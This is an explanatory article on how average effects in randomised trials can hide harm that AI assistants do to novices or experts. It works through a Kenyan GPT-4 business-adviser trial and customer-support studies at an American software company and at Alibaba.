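# Detecting AI systems that help skilled users and harm novices

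## How an average can hide harm to novices

Researchers usually test whether an AI assistant improves people's work by comparing people who have it with people who do not, and they tend to report only the mean difference between the two groups. That difference can be positive even when some people do worse than they would have done without the AI. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues (2026) found that an AI adviser hurt Kenyan business owners who were already doing badly, with no clear change in the average.

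The users most at risk of going unnoticed are novices, meaning people with little skill at the task in hand.

### Trials, averages and subgroups

Randomised controlled trials are the standard way to measure how an AI affects people's work. Researchers randomly choose which participants get the AI, and the rest, the control group, work as they normally would. The two groups should then be alike in ability and motivation, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow, so a later gap in their results is evidence about the AI's effect. Comparing volunteers who already use AI with people who don't gives much weaker evidence, because early adopters are often more skilled or motivated to begin with.

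People in AI policy call these trials "human uplift studies". Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, use the term but call it a misnomer, since some of the trials find no improvement. The neutral term is "effect", which can be positive, negative or zero. The average effect is the mean outcome of people with the AI minus the mean outcome of people without it. A subgroup effect is the same difference within one group, such as novices.

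Take an invented case. A hundred people use an AI system on a task with a score out of 100. Seventy are skilled, and each gains 10 points. Thirty are novices, and each loses 8. The average effect weights each group by its share:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−8) = 7 − 2.4 = +4.6 points

A manager who sees only the average gain of 4.6 points will probably buy the system, even though the novices, nearly a third of its users, are worse off. The average would turn negative only if the novices lost more than 23 points each.

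The average also depends on the mix of participants. With the same gains and losses but equal numbers of skilled users and novices, it falls to +1, and at about 56% novices it reaches zero. A larger trial with the original mix would estimate the +4.6 more precisely, but the average would still hide the harm to novices. *Individualized prescriptive inference in ischaemic stroke*, a medical paper, describes the extreme case, in which two equal groups with opposite responses push the average towards zero however many patients the trial enrols.

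*Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) uses four graphs to show that different individual effects can produce the same average effect, 0.1. In the first, everybody gains exactly 0.1. In the second, everybody gains between 0 and 0.2. In the third, some people gain a lot and others lose. In the fourth, most people gain nothing and a few gain a lot.

The invented case is unrealistic in giving every person a known gain or loss. In practice, nobody can observe the AI's effect on an individual directly, because a person does the task either with the AI or without it, and someone who does it both ways will be more practised or more tired the second time. A trial can estimate the average effect on novices because it puts novices in both groups, but that average can also hide differences. A mean loss of 8 points among novices could mean that each lost 8 points, or that a fifth of them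 lost 40 and the rest lost nothing. Randomising who gets the AI also does not show that lack of skill *caused* the loss, because novices may differ from skilled users in other ways, such as being younger, busier or less confident.

Medical researchers have argued for decades about how often a treatment helps some patients and harms others. Kravitz, Duan and Braslow (2004), in *Evidence-based medicine, heterogeneity of treatment effects, and the trouble with averages*, warned that a trial's average can conceal large benefits for some patients and harm for a few. In *Need for individual causal effects*, the statistician Stef van Buuren describes the later disagreement. Rothwell held in 2005 that real differences in effect are very rare, especially reversals between groups, while Brand and Xie argued in 2010 that differences are the norm. Rothwell's view is a good reason to demand solid evidence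 before announcing that an AI harms novices, but it may not fully apply to AI. A drug's effect on the body depends little on what the patient thinks of it, whereas an AI's advice changes an outcome only through what the user does with it, which leaves more room for skill to matter.

Trials measure performance in different units, such as exam marks, profits or minutes per task, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and it measures how spread out scores are. Suppose the control group's scores in the invented case have an SD of 20 points. The average effect is then 0.23 SD, the skilled users' gain 0.5 SD and the novices' loss 0.4 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 0.4 SD takes someone from the middle of the control group to about the 34th percentile. But if the novices'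 own scores have an SD of 10, the same 8-point loss is 0.8 SD, so the size of the converted effect depends on which group's SD the researchers use.

### Levelling, amplification and crossover

Levelling means novices gain more than experts. Amplification means experts gain more than novices, though novices may gain too. Crossover means one skill group gains while another ends up worse off. In the invented example below, the two groups are the same size, and without the AI novices score 40 points and experts score 70.

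| Pattern | Effect on novices | Effect on experts | Average effect | Gap with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling | +8 | +2 | +5 | 24 |
| Amplification | +2 | +8 | +5 | 36 |
| Crossover, novices harmed | −4 | +14 | +5 | 48 |
| Crossover, experts harmed | +14 | −4 | +5 | 12 |

The average effect is the same in every row, so it cannot be used to distinguish them. The gap between experts and novices is only slightly more useful. It narrows most in the last row, but partly because experts get worse. Under amplification it widens, even though novices score 42 instead of the 40 they would have scored without the AI.

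An AI system harms novices if they do worse with it than similar novices do without it, regardless of how much experts gain. Novices who gain less than experts are therefore not harmed by this test. The widening gap may still matter, for example where novices and experts compete for the same promotion, but that is a separate problem and needs separate evidence. An estimate below zero is also not enough to show harm, because in a trial with few novices an apparent loss of 4 points can easily be due to chance.

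*AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (2025) uses the term "equalizer" for levelling, and Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, contrast levelling with "widening". "Widening" is ambiguous because it describes the gap, so it fits both amplification and a crossover that harms novices. Statisticians group all these patterns under "heterogeneity of treatment effect", which *Predictive approaches to heterogeneous treatment effects* defines as non-random variation in an effect's direction or magnitude. A crossover occurs when the effect's direction differs between novices and skilled users.

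Dividing users into two groups is also a simplification, since skill comes in degrees. Gelman and colleagues sketch four ways an effect can vary with a starting characteristic such as skill. As skill rises, the effect may climb steadily, appear only above a threshold, level off at a plateau, or peak in the middle and vanish at both ends. They also point out that all four shapes would look nearly straight in data from only the upper half of the range. A trial whose weakest participants are moderately competent could therefore miss the effect on beginners.

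### Four meanings of "novice"

Researchers use the word "novice" for at least four kinds of people. Some had poor marks, sales or ratings before the AI was introduced. Some have been in the job for only a few months. Some know little about the subject, whatever their marks or years of service. Others have little practice with AI, so they don't know how to phrase a request or when to distrust the reply.

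People are often novices in one sense and experts in another. An accountant with twenty years' experience who has never used a chatbot is an expert in accounting but a novice with AI. A gifted recruit may outperform experienced colleagues within weeks. A low performer may know the subject well but have had a bad year.

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, measured several of these separately in one trial. Their 179 participants, mostly engineering students at Texas A&M University, had three days to teach themselves how language models work, using either ChatGPT or ordinary resources. Before the trial, the researchers recorded each student's grade average and gave a 15-question exam on the subject. They counted anyone with fewer than eight correct answers as a novice. They also asked students to rate their own skill at using AI, which covers prompting it and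 checking its output. A student could be a novice on the exam and still be an expert at prompting. The self-rating is the weakest of these measures because people can misjudge their own skill.

People also overcome a lack of practice with AI faster than the other kinds of inexperience. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected a complete newcomer to generative AI to gain little from it, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. A finding about people new to AI can therefore go out of date even if the model doesn't change.

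Some studies use a proxy to identify novices. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) compares people with more and less schooling, a distinction that overlaps with several meanings of "novice" but matches none exactly. A result about novices is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers identified them, and two trials whose results seem to conflict may have studied different kinds of people.

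Baseline skill is a user's skill before they get the AI, so researchers also need to measure it before then. If they sort people by scores from a task done with the AI, those scores already include its effect, and a novice whom it helped a great deal may be classed as an expert. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, therefore asks researchers to record participants' experience, subject competence, performance on a trial task and familiarity with AI before randomly assigning them to groups.

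### With the AI and without it

A person's assisted and unaided performance can change in opposite directions. Assisted performance is how well they do the task while using the AI, and unaided performance is how well they do a comparable task without it, usually after a period of use.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give the distinction an exact form. Imagine a novice on one particular day, three months into a trial, under four different histories. With no AI at any point, the novice scores 40. With the AI for the first time that day, 52. With the AI every day up to and including that one, 49. With the AI every day until then, but not on the day itself, 35. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects from such comparisons:

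- The immediate effect compares first-time use with no use: 52 − 40 = +12.
- The habituation effect compares long use with first-time use: 49 − 52 = −3.
- The global effect compares long use with no use: 49 − 40 = +9, the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
- The skilling effect compares someone who has just lost the AI with someone who never had it: 35 − 40 = −5.

A trial that measured only assisted performance would correctly report a gain of 9 points but miss the 5 points of lost skill. Wang and Baiocchi wrote their definitions for tools that make a single recommendation, such as a diagnosis, though they expect the same ideas to hold for language models. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of such tools and found only 51 that dealt with changes in people's behaviour over repeated use.

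Whether performance with or without the AI matters more depends on the setting. A loss of unaided skill may be acceptable for a clerk who will always have the AI, but not for a student who faces an exam without it or a nurse whose system goes down.

### Offered the AI, or using it

Some people who get access to an AI never open it. The effect of access, or intention-to-treat effect, compares everyone whom the researchers offered the AI with everyone whom they did not, users and non-users alike. The effect of use, or local average treatment effect, is the effect among people who use the AI because they were offered it. If the offer changes results only by getting people to use the AI, then:

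effect of use = effect of access ÷ difference in the share using the AI

Suppose 40% of the novices with access use the assistant, nobody in the control group does, and the effect of access is −4 points. The effect of use is then −4 ÷ 0.4 = −10 points. Lobentanzer (2026) explains in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* that people who don't adopt the tool dilute the measured effect. This applies to harm as well as benefit, so a mild average loss across all novices can be a severe loss for the minority who use the assistant.

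Uneven take-up can also look like amplification, even when the tool works equally well for experts and novices. If the AI adds 5 points for anyone who uses it, and 80% of experts but only 20% of novices do, access raises the average expert score by 4 points and the average novice score by 1. An employer deciding whether to offer the AI to everyone needs the effect of access, while a designer who wants to know what the tool does to its users needs the effect of use. Comparing users with non-users gives neither, because people choose whether to use it.

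### Why the harm can stay quiet

A trainee bookkeeper might ask an AI how to record a lease and get a clear, courteous answer based on the wrong country's accounting rules. The trainee would finish early, pleased with the help, and the ledger would look tidy until an auditor found the error the following spring.

No one would have noticed a problem in that first week. The trainee would have reported being satisfied in a survey, since they never saw the entry they would have made without the AI, perhaps after asking a colleague. A supervisor skimming the ledger would have seen neat work. Trial scores can mislead in the same way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI can raise scores by making answers more fluent or just longer, so that a weak answer gets the marks of a good one. An experienced bookkeeper would probably have caught the error,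 because checking an answer takes knowledge of the subject. Dang and Nguyen observe that weaker students lack this knowledge.

Skills that fade through disuse cause no trouble while the AI is running, and a trial that lasts one afternoon cannot detect the loss. Dropout can also hide harm, because if the novices who fare worst with the AI leave the trial, the measured effect on novices looks better. The guidelines therefore treat a higher dropout rate in one group as a possible sign of harm in its own right.

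## Business advice for small firms in Kenya

The Kenyan trial avoided two of these problems. Nicholas Otis, Rowan Clarke, Solène Delecourt, David Holtz and Rembrand Koning tracked sales and profits instead of satisfaction, and 97% of participants completed every survey. Their paper in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% among businesses that were already doing badly.

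"Novice" here means an owner with low past performance. The researchers grouped owners by their businesses' earlier sales and profits. These measure skill only indirectly, because a busy location or extra capital also raises profits.

### The adviser and the guides

Recruitment began in May 2023 through Facebook advertisements, with help from the Busara Center, a Kenyan research organisation. The advertisements offered business owners a short paid survey and didn't mention AI, so they were unlikely to attract people who were especially keen on the technology. The researchers excluded anyone who didn't run a business, failed an attention check or missed any of three surveys over about three months. According to the paper's online appendix, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, the 640 who remained had an average age of 26, and just over half had finished college. Food, clothing and farming were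 the most common trades. Only 16% had been in business for three years or more, so most of the high performers were fairly new to it too.

The researchers randomly gave 322 owners an AI assistant and 318 a set of business guides, balancing the groups on gender and past performance. The assistant ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and owners wrote to it over WhatsApp. Its standing instructions were to act as a mentor to Kenyan entrepreneurs with little money and to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions. The suggestions were numbered, so an owner could type "2" to get more detail on the second. A short introduction taught owners to describe their business in detail and warned them that the advice could be wrong.

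The control group received links to training guides from the International Labour Organization. Giving both groups some kind of help was meant to make gratitude or high expectations less likely to distort one group's answers. Earlier research had found that people rarely read such guides, and only one participant ever mentioned using them.

The researchers ran four follow-up surveys between September and early November 2023. In each, they asked owners for their sales and profits over the past week and the past month. Owners entered zero if all their businesses had closed. The researchers combined the four figures into one index, measured in standard deviations. They used the same index from before the trial to measure baseline skill, and split owners at the median into low and high performers.

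### Results

The published paper gives the headline results, and the appendix adds p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the AI had no effect. The researchers corrected the p-values for the number of tests they ran, because running more tests makes chance findings more likely. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, a February 2024 draft by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, has the fullest set of estimates. It includes 95% confidence intervals, which show the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

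| | Published result | Corrected p-value | Draft estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | No detectable effect | 0.32 | +0.05 SD (−0.06 to 0.16) |
| Low performers | Nearly 10% worse | 0.02 | −0.09 SD (−0.15 to −0.03) |
| High performers | Possibly over 15% better | 0.09 | +0.19 SD (−0.02 to 0.38) |
| Gap between the two effects | Over 0.20 SD | 0.02 | 0.27 SD (0.06 to 0.48) |

The evidence that low performers lost income is stronger than the evidence that high performers gained it, even though the loss is smaller. The interval for low performers lies entirely below zero, while the interval for high performers includes zero. High performers' incomes vary much more, and a few very large ones can shift their average considerably. The interval for the difference between the groups also excludes zero, which is fairly good evidence that the AI affected them differently. The trial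 therefore probably shows a crossover, with well-supported harm to low performers and likely but unproven benefit to high performers.

The result for all owners is compatible with either a small loss or a gain about as large as some business training programmes achieve, so it doesn't show that the AI had no average effect.

A loss of 0.09 SD is a substantial share of a low performer's income. The SD describes the spread among all control businesses, including the large ones, and low performers earn much less than that group as a whole. About 90% of the low performers with access asked the assistant at least one question, so the effect of using it was only slightly larger than the effect of having access, at about −0.10 SD on the draft's figures.

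The spread of profits is also a hint that the AI's effects were uneven. Average monthly profit after the rollout was almost the same in both groups, at 25,987 shillings with the AI and 25,699 without it. But the standard deviation was 34,083 shillings in the AI group and 27,924 in the control group, although the two standard deviations had been within 4% of each other before the rollout. This doesn't establish harm, because gains among high performers alone could produce the difference, but it would have been a reason to look beyond the average.

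### From questions to decisions

The researchers looked for the point at which low and high performers diverged. They used every message between the owners and the assistant, along with the owners' descriptions of what they had changed in their businesses.

Otis and colleagues found little difference between the questions low and high performers asked. Low performers sent 18.7 messages on average and high performers 15.5, with medians of 9 and 8. Both groups asked mostly about new business ideas, farming and money. In a revised draft from mid-2024, the researchers trained a model to predict from the questions whether an owner was a low or high performer. It was right 49% of the time, slightly worse than always guessing the larger group.

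The advice was also similar. The median owner in each group received 15 suggestions, and a model trained on the assistant's answers was no better at distinguishing the groups.

Both low and high performers also seem to have acted on the advice, high performers slightly more so. The researchers checked whether words from the assistant's answers later appeared in an owner's description of business changes, after allowing for words the owner had already used in the questions. A word's presence in the advice made it 2.6 percentage points more likely to appear in a low performer's description and 3.4 points more likely to appear in a high performer's.

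The clearest difference was in what owners chose to do. In the control group, 41% of low performers mentioned discounts or advertising when describing their changes, and access to the AI raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Among high performers, the AI had no clear effect on this, but those with access were about 10 percentage points more likely to mention the assistant itself. They also used more unusual words, a rough sign that their changes were specific to their business. The researchers write in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, that one started renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafé and another found a way to keep the power on during blackouts.

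A price cut can easily reduce profit. If a shop buys an item for 80 shillings and cuts its selling price from 100 to 90, it has to sell twice as many to make the same profit. Advertising can also reduce profit, because the owner pays for it whether or not customers come.

Two conversations in the appendix show how owners handled the suggestions. A milk seller with below-median performance had raised prices after the supplier did and was losing customers. The seller picked flexible pricing from the first list of suggestions, and the assistant then proposed bulk discounts, a loyalty scheme and buy-one-get-one-free offers, all of which could be costly for a seller whose margins were already tight. The seller later tried yoghurt, without success. An above-median owner of a fast-food stall near a minibus terminus argued with the assistant more. The owner pointed out that unusual dishes would cost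 more to make, that the stall's customers had little money, and that feedback from passengers passing through might not be reliable. These are only two cases, but they illustrate the researchers' explanation that strong owners were better at telling which suggestions suited their business.

That explanation is less certain than the loss itself. High performers in the control group mentioned discounts or advertising 55% of the time, slightly more than low performers with the AI did, so these tactics can't be bad for every business. Low performers may have used them where they didn't fit. But the researchers did not randomise which suggestions people followed, so they cannot show that discounts or advertising caused the losses.

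The text analysis was also exploratory. The researchers had planned to explain any differences with seven survey measures, including management practices, time management and innovation, but these showed no consistent pattern. In the February 2024 draft, they wrote that low performers did worse because they sought help with harder tasks. By the middle of that year, they had replaced this explanation with differences in which advice owners acted on.

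### How well the finding holds up

Researchers who divide people into subgroups after seeing the results can easily find a harmed group by chance. Otis and colleagues planned their split by past performance, registering the analysis on 21 August 2023, about two weeks before the typical owner completed the first follow-up survey. They intended to test three characteristics, and the other two, gender and frequent use of ChatGPT, made no detectable difference. After correction for all three tests, the p-value for past performance was 0.03. The direction of the result was surprising because earlier experiments had mostly found that weaker workers gained more.

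The researchers compared low performers who had the AI with low performers who did not. Weak businesses often recover somewhat after a bad spell, and strong ones slip back, but this doesn't explain the result because both groups of low performers should have recovered equally.

The researchers had some freedom in choosing their main outcome. Their plan listed four versions of the performance index, two in plain shillings and two on a scale similar to a logarithm. They focus on the plain versions, and the other two gave weaker results. They have a sound reason for this choice, because on the logarithm-like scale a business reporting zero sales becomes an extreme outlier, and the result depends on whether one counts in shillings or thousands of shillings. Still, a finding that held equally well on all four versions would be more convincing.

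Owners reported all the sales and profit figures. If those with the AI wanted to please the researchers, they would probably have exaggerated their success, which might explain part of the high performers' gain but not the low performers' loss. The assistant also sometimes recommended budgeting and record keeping, and an owner who starts writing down expenses may report lower profits without earning less. But low performers also reported lower sales, which better expense records wouldn't explain.

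Two months is also too short to show whether the harm lasts. A new product or an advertising campaign can cost money before it earns any, so some of the losses might have reversed. They might instead have grown if customers had learned to wait for the next discount.

The estimates changed modestly between versions, but the basic pattern held throughout. The gap was 0.27 SD in both 2024 drafts, nearly 0.25 in a later preprint of *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, and "over 0.20" in the published paper. The low performers' loss grew from about 8% to nearly 10%. The high performers' gain stayed at just over 15%, though the published paper says more cautiously that they "may have" benefited.

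It is less clear how much practice the owners had with AI. According to the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 80% had never used ChatGPT or a similar tool, but the appendix shows that 36% used ChatGPT at least once a week before the trial. These figures can't both be right. The uncertainty matters because people can gain experience with AI quickly.

GPT-4 is also now an old model. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), which studied small-business workers in Kenya and Nigeria in 2023, describes AI tools of that period failing on local languages, markets and places. A newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes, and could ask better questions before giving advice. The owner would still have to supply facts such as what the shop next door charges, and decide which suggestion to follow. It is not known whether low performers would lose as much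 today.

### Other evidence on AI and business owners

No direct replication of the Kenyan trial appears to have come out by December 2026. Klinger (2024), in *Kenya AI Mentor (Otis et al) Revised*, reported that Otis had forthcoming work testing a differently designed AI mentor on a similar population, with "quite different" results. Klinger compared the original assistant to a brainstorming engine, which suits people who can already recognise a good idea. Holtz told Columbia Business School that the experiment was "just a few tweaks away" from something likely to benefit most people. A trial that reports results for low performers separately would be needed to confirm that.

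The closest evidence to the contrary comes from technology start-ups. Cao and Bhatia (2025), in *How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compared types of digital product for which AI use was common with types for which it was rare, before and after AI coding tools became widely available. New launches rose by 42% more where AI use was common. The effect was about twice as large for founders without managerial experience or education, who are novices at running a business. The average effect on venture capital funding was close to zero, and founders with technical experience fared better.

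These results and the Kenyan ones can both be true. AI tools may help inexperienced founders start a business, but the business can still lose money, and expertise still affects how well it does. The study also has a weaker design, because the researchers did not randomise who used AI, and the product types may have differed in other ways.

Other trials have tested different kinds of help. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), students who practised with an AI system scored 67.6% on a business plan, against 60.5% for the control group. But the trial had only 52 students, 16 of them in the control group, and a good plan does not guarantee a profitable business. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) studied 515 fast-growing start-ups and showed some of them how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. The start-ups that saw these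 examples found 44% more uses for AI than the rest. This suggests guidance can change how businesses use AI, although high-growth start-ups are very different from Kenyan market traders.

Claims without a control group deserve much less weight. *Scaling Business Coaching and Support to Young People Across Rural Kenya*, by the charity Educate!, reports that incomes rose by 62% among young people who received coaching and support through a platform combining AI with human advisers. In the trial by Otis and colleagues, the control group's average monthly profit rose by 28% without AI.

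## Customer support agents

The Kenyan researchers had to rely on business owners' own reports of their profits. Customer support companies log every chat, so researchers can see how quickly an agent worked, how the customer rated the help and whether the customer came back with the same problem. Two large studies used such records, one at an American software company and one at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group. In both, the weakest agents gained most from an AI assistant, while the best agents' service seems to have got worse.

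### A gradual rollout at a software company

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions from small American businesses, often about payroll, taxes or logging in. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines. Their AI assistant ran on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model than the one in the Kenyan trial. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies and links to technical documents, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Its developer had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers.

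The company did not randomise access to the tool, apart from a small pilot. Agents got it at different times, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, partly because only two people were available to train them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in agents' results after they get the tool with the change over the same months among agents who don't have it. This removes fixed differences between agents. But managers chose who went first, and if they favoured people who were about to improve anyway, the estimates are too high. The pilot also showed a productivity gain, though the researchers could identify only the 22 agents who had received the tool and had to compare them with everyone still waiting for it.

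On average, access raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15%, from about 2.0 to 2.3. (The figure of 14% that still circulates comes from a 2023 draft.)

The researchers looked at two kinds of novice: agents with low past performance and agents with little experience. They ranked agents on speed, share of problems solved and customer satisfaction over three months, then divided them into fifths. The lowest fifth solved 36% more problems per hour with the tool, while the highest fifth showed no significant change. Agents in their first month solved about 0.7 more problems per hour with the tool, while those with over a year's experience gained nothing. The analysis of past performance controlled for experience, and vice versa, so low skill and inexperience both seem to matter. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months'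 experience who didn't.

This is levelling, at least in productivity, but quality fell among the most skilled and experienced agents. For agents as a whole, the share of problems solved rose by 1.3 percentage points and customer satisfaction barely changed, and neither change was statistically significant. Among the most skilled fifth, both measures fell by small but statistically significant amounts. They also fell among agents with more than a year's experience. A company that checked only its average quality scores would have missed these declines.

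The evidence for this decline is weaker than the evidence that novices gained. The researchers identified the top fifth partly by recent solving rates and satisfaction scores, so the group probably included some agents who had done unusually well for a few months and would have declined anyway. To check for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues plotted problems solved per hour before and after the rollout, and found a steady rise among both strong and weak agents. But the plot didn't cover the two measures that fell. The analysis by skill also compares top agents with the general trend, not with equally skilled agents who were still waiting for the tool.

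The researchers think the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents. After the rollout, weak and strong agents' messages became more alike in wording, with weak agents changing more. Top agents had little to learn from a tool that imitated them. The researchers suggest that it may have distracted them, or tempted them to send an adequate suggestion when they could have written something better. Top agents followed the suggestions about as often as everyone else, and more often over time, but the data don't directly link this to the drop in quality.

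### When the tool went down

The assistant occasionally failed for a few minutes to a few hours, which allowed the researchers to measure how agents performed without it. During these outages, agents who had been using the assistant still finished chats about 15% to 25% faster than before they got it. The improvement was small when the outage came one month after an agent started using the assistant and larger after three months, which suggests that agents had learned from it. Agents who had followed its suggestions closely in their first month improved most clearly, and those who had mostly ignored them did not improve.

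These estimates are rough. Outages were rare, and customers may have brought different problems during them. The apparent gain is also larger than the 10% to 15% the researchers found when the tool was working, and learning alone can't easily explain the difference. The researchers could measure only the length of each chat, because they didn't know which chats had solved the customer's problem. They also grouped agents by how closely each agent followed the tool's suggestions rather than by skill. The results are therefore evidence against a general loss of skill, but they can't rule out a loss among novices.

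### A randomised trial at Alibaba

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied agents on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, who handled refunds, exchanges and other after-sales problems. For four weeks from 23 January 2024, 2,895 randomly chosen agents had an AI assistant and another 3,045 did not. The assistant used Alibaba's Qwen language models to draft a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. For example, if a customer was waiting for an exchange, it might identify the status of the request and offer to speed it up. The agent could send the draft with one click, edit it or ignore it.

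Ni and colleagues sorted the agents into fifths by their average customer rating in the four weeks before the trial. "Novice" and "expert" here refer to agents with low and high past ratings. All the agents, including the experts, had been in the job for less than a year, most of them for four or five months.

On average, access to the assistant cut the time agents took to identify a problem by about 8% and raised customer ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, from an earlier average of 3.46. It made no difference to the share of customers who returned with the same problem within three days, which was about 38%. The results by fifth look very different from these averages, which look like a modest success.

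| Agents, by earlier rating | Rating before the trial | Effect of access on rating | Effect of access on share of customers returning | Use of the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 2.18 | +0.812 | 0.0 points | 39.3% |
| Second fifth | 2.88 | +0.185 | −0.1 points | 25.3% |
| Third fifth | 3.27 | +0.076 | −0.2 points | 21.9% |
| Fourth fifth | 3.64 | −0.024 | −0.3 points | 18.0% |
| Highest fifth | 4.01 | −0.283 | +0.9 points | 18.3% |

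The ratings show a crossover in which experts are harmed. The loss in the highest fifth is statistically significant, as is the increase in returning customers, the only significant change in that column. One- and two-star ratings rose by 7 percentage points as a share of the top agents' ratings. The small loss in the fourth fifth could easily be due to chance.

A supervisor might not have noticed any of this, because the five groups ranked in the same order during the trial. The top agents with the assistant still averaged 3.85, far above the lowest fifth's 2.98.

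### How the fifths add up to the average

The five effects on ratings have a simple mean of +0.153, nearly four times the reported average of +0.042. Ni and colleagues do not explain the difference. They left out some agents when dividing the sample into fifths, but these accounted for only about 2% of the data. To close the gap, those agents' ratings would have had to fall by about six points, which is impossible on a scale from one to five.

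Unequal weights are a more likely explanation. The researchers calculated the average from daily records, using every day on which an agent received at least one rating, so agents with more such days count for more. Suppose the lowest fifth supplied 10% of those days, the highest 30% and the other three 20% each. The average would then be:

0.1 × 0.812 + 0.2 × (0.185 + 0.076 − 0.024) + 0.3 × (−0.283) = +0.044

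That is almost exactly the reported figure. The weights are invented, but the usage figures also suggest that low-rated agents handled fewer chats. The simple mean of the five groups' usage rates is 24.6%, yet agents used the assistant in only 21.5% of all chats. The lowest-rated fifth used it most, so they probably handled well under a fifth of the chats.

The results by fifth have a second problem. Agents received about 37 ratings each in the four weeks before the trial, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so luck typically shifts an agent's average by about 0.3 points. As with the Kenyan businesses, some weak agents would have recovered without AI, and some strong ones would have slipped back. Luck alone could plausibly lower the top fifth's average by about 0.1 points and raise the lowest fifth's by at least as much. These shifts largely cancel out in the overall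 average but make the effects at both ends look bigger.

The Kenyan trial avoided this problem by comparing low performers only with other low performers. It is unclear whether the Alibaba estimates do the same. The published analysis adjusts for fixed differences between agents and for daily changes across the whole workforce, but lists no separate trend for each fifth. Its estimate for the lowest fifth, +0.812, is also very close to the raw change in that group's ratings, +0.797, which includes any natural recovery.

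The direction of the results is more believable than their size. The gain in the lowest fifth is probably real but smaller than 0.8 points. The loss in the highest fifth could also be smaller than it looks, and confidence that it is real depends partly on the evidence about how top agents worked.

### Several chats at once

Alibaba's agents usually handled two or three customers at a time. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how top agents divided their attention. It helped at the start of a chat, when the agent had to work out the problem and propose a solution. A top agent who finished that stage quickly could move on to another customer, leaving the first one waiting while the refund or exchange went through.

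The researchers tested this by tracking the order of each agent's messages. If an agent wrote to customer A, then to customer B, and later went back to A, they counted the interval as time away from A. They then estimated the effect of using the assistant in every chat, compared with none. Among the top fifth of agents, full use increased time away by about 24%, though the evidence was weak (p < 0.1). Time away did not increase in any other fifth. Top agents also took about 9% longer to reply. These delays came in the later stages of the chat, after the assistant's role had ended, which is also when time away increased most clearly.

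The timing of customers' return visits fits this account. With full use, the share of the top agents' customers who came back within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points, while the share who came back between ten minutes and three days later hardly changed. Customers who return within minutes may have given up on a slow chat and started another. If the agents had given bad solutions, more customers would probably have returned a day or two later, for example when a refund failed to arrive.

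The researchers call this evidence suggestive because they did not randomise how often agents switched between chats. One of their supporting observations also does little to distinguish top agents from the rest. About half of the top agents' switches led to a chat in its opening stage, when the assistant was most useful, but the share was similar or higher in each of the other four quintiles of agents.

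The delays also look too small to explain the whole fall in ratings. Across all agents, customers waited an average of 171 seconds per chat for replies. A 9% increase would add about 15 seconds, and top agents used the assistant in fewer than one chat in five. Delays this small seem unlikely to have lowered their ratings by an average of 0.283 points, unless they were concentrated in a few chats that went very badly. Disruption may explain part of the fall, and a natural decline in ratings may explain another part.

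Ni and colleagues rejected two rival explanations, one of which was that top agents got harder cases, or cases that the assistant diagnosed less well. Although Alibaba's system considers past performance when matching customers to agents, the mix of problems was nearly the same before and during the trial, with refunds making up about 77% of the top fifth's chats in both periods. The assistant's diagnosis also matched the agent's final classification about as often for top agents as for the lowest fifth. These checks are fairly crude, since one refund can be much harder than another, but they give no sign that the assistant served top agents worse.

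The other explanation was that top agents relied too heavily on poor suggestions, which is close to what Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspected at the software company. At Alibaba, top agents used the assistant less than half as often as the lowest fifth did. They accepted 19.7% of suggestions that matched the problem they eventually recorded and 15.5% of those that did not, compared with 40.4% and 37.0% for the lowest fifth. Top agents were therefore no less selective than the lowest fifth, although neither group filtered out mismatched suggestions very well. Heavy reliance is unlikely to be the main cause, but bad suggestions could still have made some chats worse.

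The researchers also looked at whether sceptical top agents lost time checking the assistant's work. Top agents took an average of 6.4 seconds to accept or reject a suggestion, compared with 7.7 seconds for agents in the lowest fifth. Top agents' replies were also no slower in the opening stage, when they would have done this checking.

### Looking for harm at both ends

The disruption that Ni and colleagues describe may also have affected the software company. They write that agents there typically handled one chat at a time, but the company's records suggest some overlap. Before the rollout, agents completed about 2.4 chats an hour at roughly 43 minutes each, so they must have had an average of about 1.7 open at once. With the tool, the most skilled fifth completed slightly more chats per hour although each chat took as long as before, so they were probably handling more customers at once.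 Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not test whether this lowered the quality of their support.

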